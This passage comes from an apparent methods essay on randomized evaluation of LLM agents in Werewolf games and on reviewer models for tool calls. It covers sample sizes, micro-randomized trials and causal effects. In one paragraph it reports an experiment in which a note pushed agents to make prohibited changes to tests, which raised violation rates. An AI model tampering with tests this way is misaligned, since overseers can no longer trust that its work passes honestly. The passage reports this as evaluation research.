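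A decision-level outcome, such as whether a good player's vote hits a werewolf, needs fewer games because each game contains many votes. Suppose the four rates in the table were hit rates, and good players cast 12 votes per game. If all votes were independent, the evaluator would need about 1,550 votes per arm, or 130 games. But votes in the same game depend on the same speeches. If the correlation between them is 0.2, the evaluator must multiply the number of votes by:

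1 + (12 − 1) × 0.2 = 3.2

This raises the requirement to about 415 games per arm, still far below 1,550. The estimate probably also affects votes more than wins, since a good vote can still lead to a loss. If the effect on votes were 14 points instead of 7, about 100 games per arm would be enough.

Hit rates leave out much of what wins a game, including persuasive speeches, the seer's decision about when to reveal a result, and the witch's use of her potions. They can also mislead after the first day, because voting out a werewolf on the first day can lower an arm's hit rate on the second. Suppose the witch saves the first night's victim, so all nine players take part in the first vote. If the group exiles a werewolf and the remaining werewolves then kill a villager, two of Anna's six suspects on the second day are werewolves, and a random vote hits one 33% of the time. If the group exiles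 a villager instead, three of her six suspects are werewolves, and a random vote hits one 50% of the time.

To avoid this, the evaluator can use only the first vote in each game or compare each vote with the chance level at that moment. The evaluator should still report win rates as a secondary outcome, because better votes are of little use if they don't help the good side win.

### Randomizing each decision

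An evaluator can randomly decide before each vote whether to force the agent to use the signal, instead of forcing it throughout the game. Health researchers call this a micro-randomized trial. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing experimental designs, gives the example of a trial to help people stop smoking. Each time participants report how strongly they want to smoke, they have a 50% chance of receiving a prompt, and the researchers measure whether they smoke in the next three hours. Participants never get a prompt while driving, so those moments are excluded from randomization.

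*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to AI agents. In two of its three experiments, the intervention was a review by another model, which could approve a proposed tool call, replace it or suggest a message to the user. In the third, it was a note encouraging the agent to break the rules. Using the method to force a signal would extend this work.

In the review experiments, the software recorded each proposed call and the history up to that point, H, before tossing a virtual coin:

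P(A = 1 | H) = 1/2

If A = 1, the reviewer checked the call. If A = 0, the software ran it directly. The agent then continued, and its next proposed call got a new toss. The method also allows other probabilities, including ones that depend on the history, as long as the experimenter knows them and they are never 0 or 1.

The effect of intervening once depends on what happens later in the run. Sawarni and colleagues define it as:

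b(h; π) = E[Y(1; π) − Y(0; π) | H = h]

Here π is the rule for later interventions, and Y(1; π) and Y(0; π) are the final outcomes with and without an intervention now. In one version, later interventions remain random, and in another there are none. The researchers also define the gain of a whole policy, such as reviewing every order cancellation, compared with never intervening.

A game with two votes shows how these effects can differ. Suppose the good side wins 40% of games when the software forces neither vote, 44% when it forces only the first, 43% when it forces only the second and 45% when it forces both.

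| Effect | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing the first vote, with no later forcing | 44 − 40 | 4 points |
| Forcing the first vote, with a coin toss before the second | ½ × (44 − 40) + ½ × (45 − 43) | 3 points |
| Forcing both votes instead of neither | 45 − 40 | 5 points |

Forcing the first vote helps less when the software may also force the second. For an evaluator who wants to add a rule covering every vote, the relevant figure is the five-point policy gain.

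Four assumptions allow an evaluator to estimate these effects from randomized runs:

- Consistency means that the outcome of a run is the one that its sequence of interventions would produce.
- Sequential exchangeability means that, given the history, each assignment is unrelated to how the run would otherwise turn out. The coin toss ensures this.
- Positivity means that every assignment needed to evaluate a policy has some chance of occurring.
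- No interference means that interventions in one run don't affect another. Because Werewolf players influence one another, the whole game must count as one run.

If later interventions are still assigned at random, the evaluator can essentially compare the average outcome after an intervention with the average outcome without one. Sawarni and colleagues also use predictions to reduce noise, and the estimate remains unbiased even if those predictions are poor.

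The other two effects are harder to estimate. If coin tosses decide which of a game's ten eligible votes are forced, only one game in 1,024 will have no forced votes, on average. The researchers therefore use a statistical model to subtract the effects of later interventions, but this works only if the model has the right form. To check the model, they used it to estimate the gains from nine review policies in a customer-service simulation, then ran each policy directly. Both methods showed a gain for all nine policies, and the direct estimate fell within the model's 95% interval for eight.

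In one of the review experiments, the small model GPT-5 nano performed tasks on a simulated phone. Reviewing its calls to a tool that converts dates into timestamps raised the final score by an estimated 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For all time and calculation tools together, the estimate was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). An average over many decisions can therefore hide a larger effect on some of them. But the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of tools without correcting for multiple comparisons, so two or three intervals could exclude zero by chance. They recommend confirming such results in a separate trial.

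The experiment with notes is closer to a forced signal because it adds text to the agent's context. After a failed attempt at a programming problem, the agent received either a neutral note or one encouraging it to make a prohibited change to the tests. The encouraging note raised the rate of violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points when the agent had one attempt left, though the intervals overlap. The control group also received a note, so receiving a note can't by itself explain the effect.

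### Applying this to a forced signal

In Werewolf, the evaluator could ask each good player for a provisional vote, then toss a coin to decide whether to tell the agent to follow the estimate or ask it to confirm its vote. The evaluator could then count how often the agent switched when its provisional vote differed from the estimate. However, an agent may be less willing to change a vote it has already stated.

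The evaluator could also randomize the estimate's content before every vote. *Personalizing digital mental health* describes a trial that randomized the type and timing of text messages each day. But a Werewolf agent that has seen a shuffled estimate may distrust the real one at the next vote. It is safer to use either the real or the shuffled estimate for the whole game and randomize only the instruction before each vote. The software should still remove each instruction from the context after the vote so that it doesn't influence later votes.

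A forced vote still affects later decisions after the instruction is removed, and all the votes in a game share the same final result. Sawarni and colleagues therefore combine the data from each run before calculating uncertainty, treating runs rather than individual decisions as independent.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) separates an action's direct effect from its effect through later choices. The evaluator changes one action and lets the run continue freely to measure the total effect, then repeats the change with all later actions held fixed to measure the direct effect. In Mahale's example, redrawing the result of a crucial search lowers the expected outcome from 1 to 0.5, but only to 0.75 when the later action stays the same. In Werewolf, this method could show how much of a forced vote's effect came from other players' reactions. However, the fixed actions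 may no longer make sense. For example, Carl might defend himself against an accusation that Anna no longer makes.

If the software can save and copy a game, the evaluator can also continue the same game with and without forcing the agent to use the signal. Xiao and colleagues made this kind of comparison on 106 tasks in which the agent had seen outdated information. Looking again turned 17 failures into successes and 10 successes into failures, a net gain of 6.6 points. A similar count for a forced signal would show whether a small average effect came from larger effects that partly cancelled out.

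Their model always chose the most likely next token, so the two continuations differed only because of the intervention. If a model samples its replies, the evaluator needs many continuations from each copy. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses this approach, and its baseline resamples the agent's decision without changing anything else.

### What each pattern of results permits

Mahale gives an extreme example of why the evaluator must first check whether forcing changed any decisions. If an experimenter always replaces an agent's action with an identical one, the measured effect will be zero, however important the action was.

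In the table, uptake rises if the real signal's content affects decisions more when the signal is required than when it is offered. The outcome improves if the real signal gives better results when required than when offered. There is a placebo effect if requiring the shuffled signal improves the outcome about as much as requiring a useful signal does. "No" in the outcome and placebo columns means the interval is narrow enough to rule out a worthwhile gain. If the interval is too wide for that, as in the original Werewolf test, the result is inconclusive.

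| Uptake rises? | Outcome improves? | Placebo effect? | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Using the content more helped in this setting, though perhaps without changing the agent's reasoning |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The instruction may explain the gain, so there is no clear evidence that the content helped |
| Yes | No | No | Greater use of the signal brought no worthwhile gain under this form of forcing |
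| Yes | No | Yes | The real content may have cancelled out a benefit from the instruction |
| No | Yes | No | The content may have worked in a way that the uptake measure missed, so the test needs repeating with a better measure |
| No | Yes | Yes | The gain probably came from a side effect of the instruction |
| No | No | No | The forcing didn't increase use, so the test can't show whether greater use would help |
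| No | No | Yes | The instruction helped only with false content, so the evaluator should look for a fault and repeat the test |
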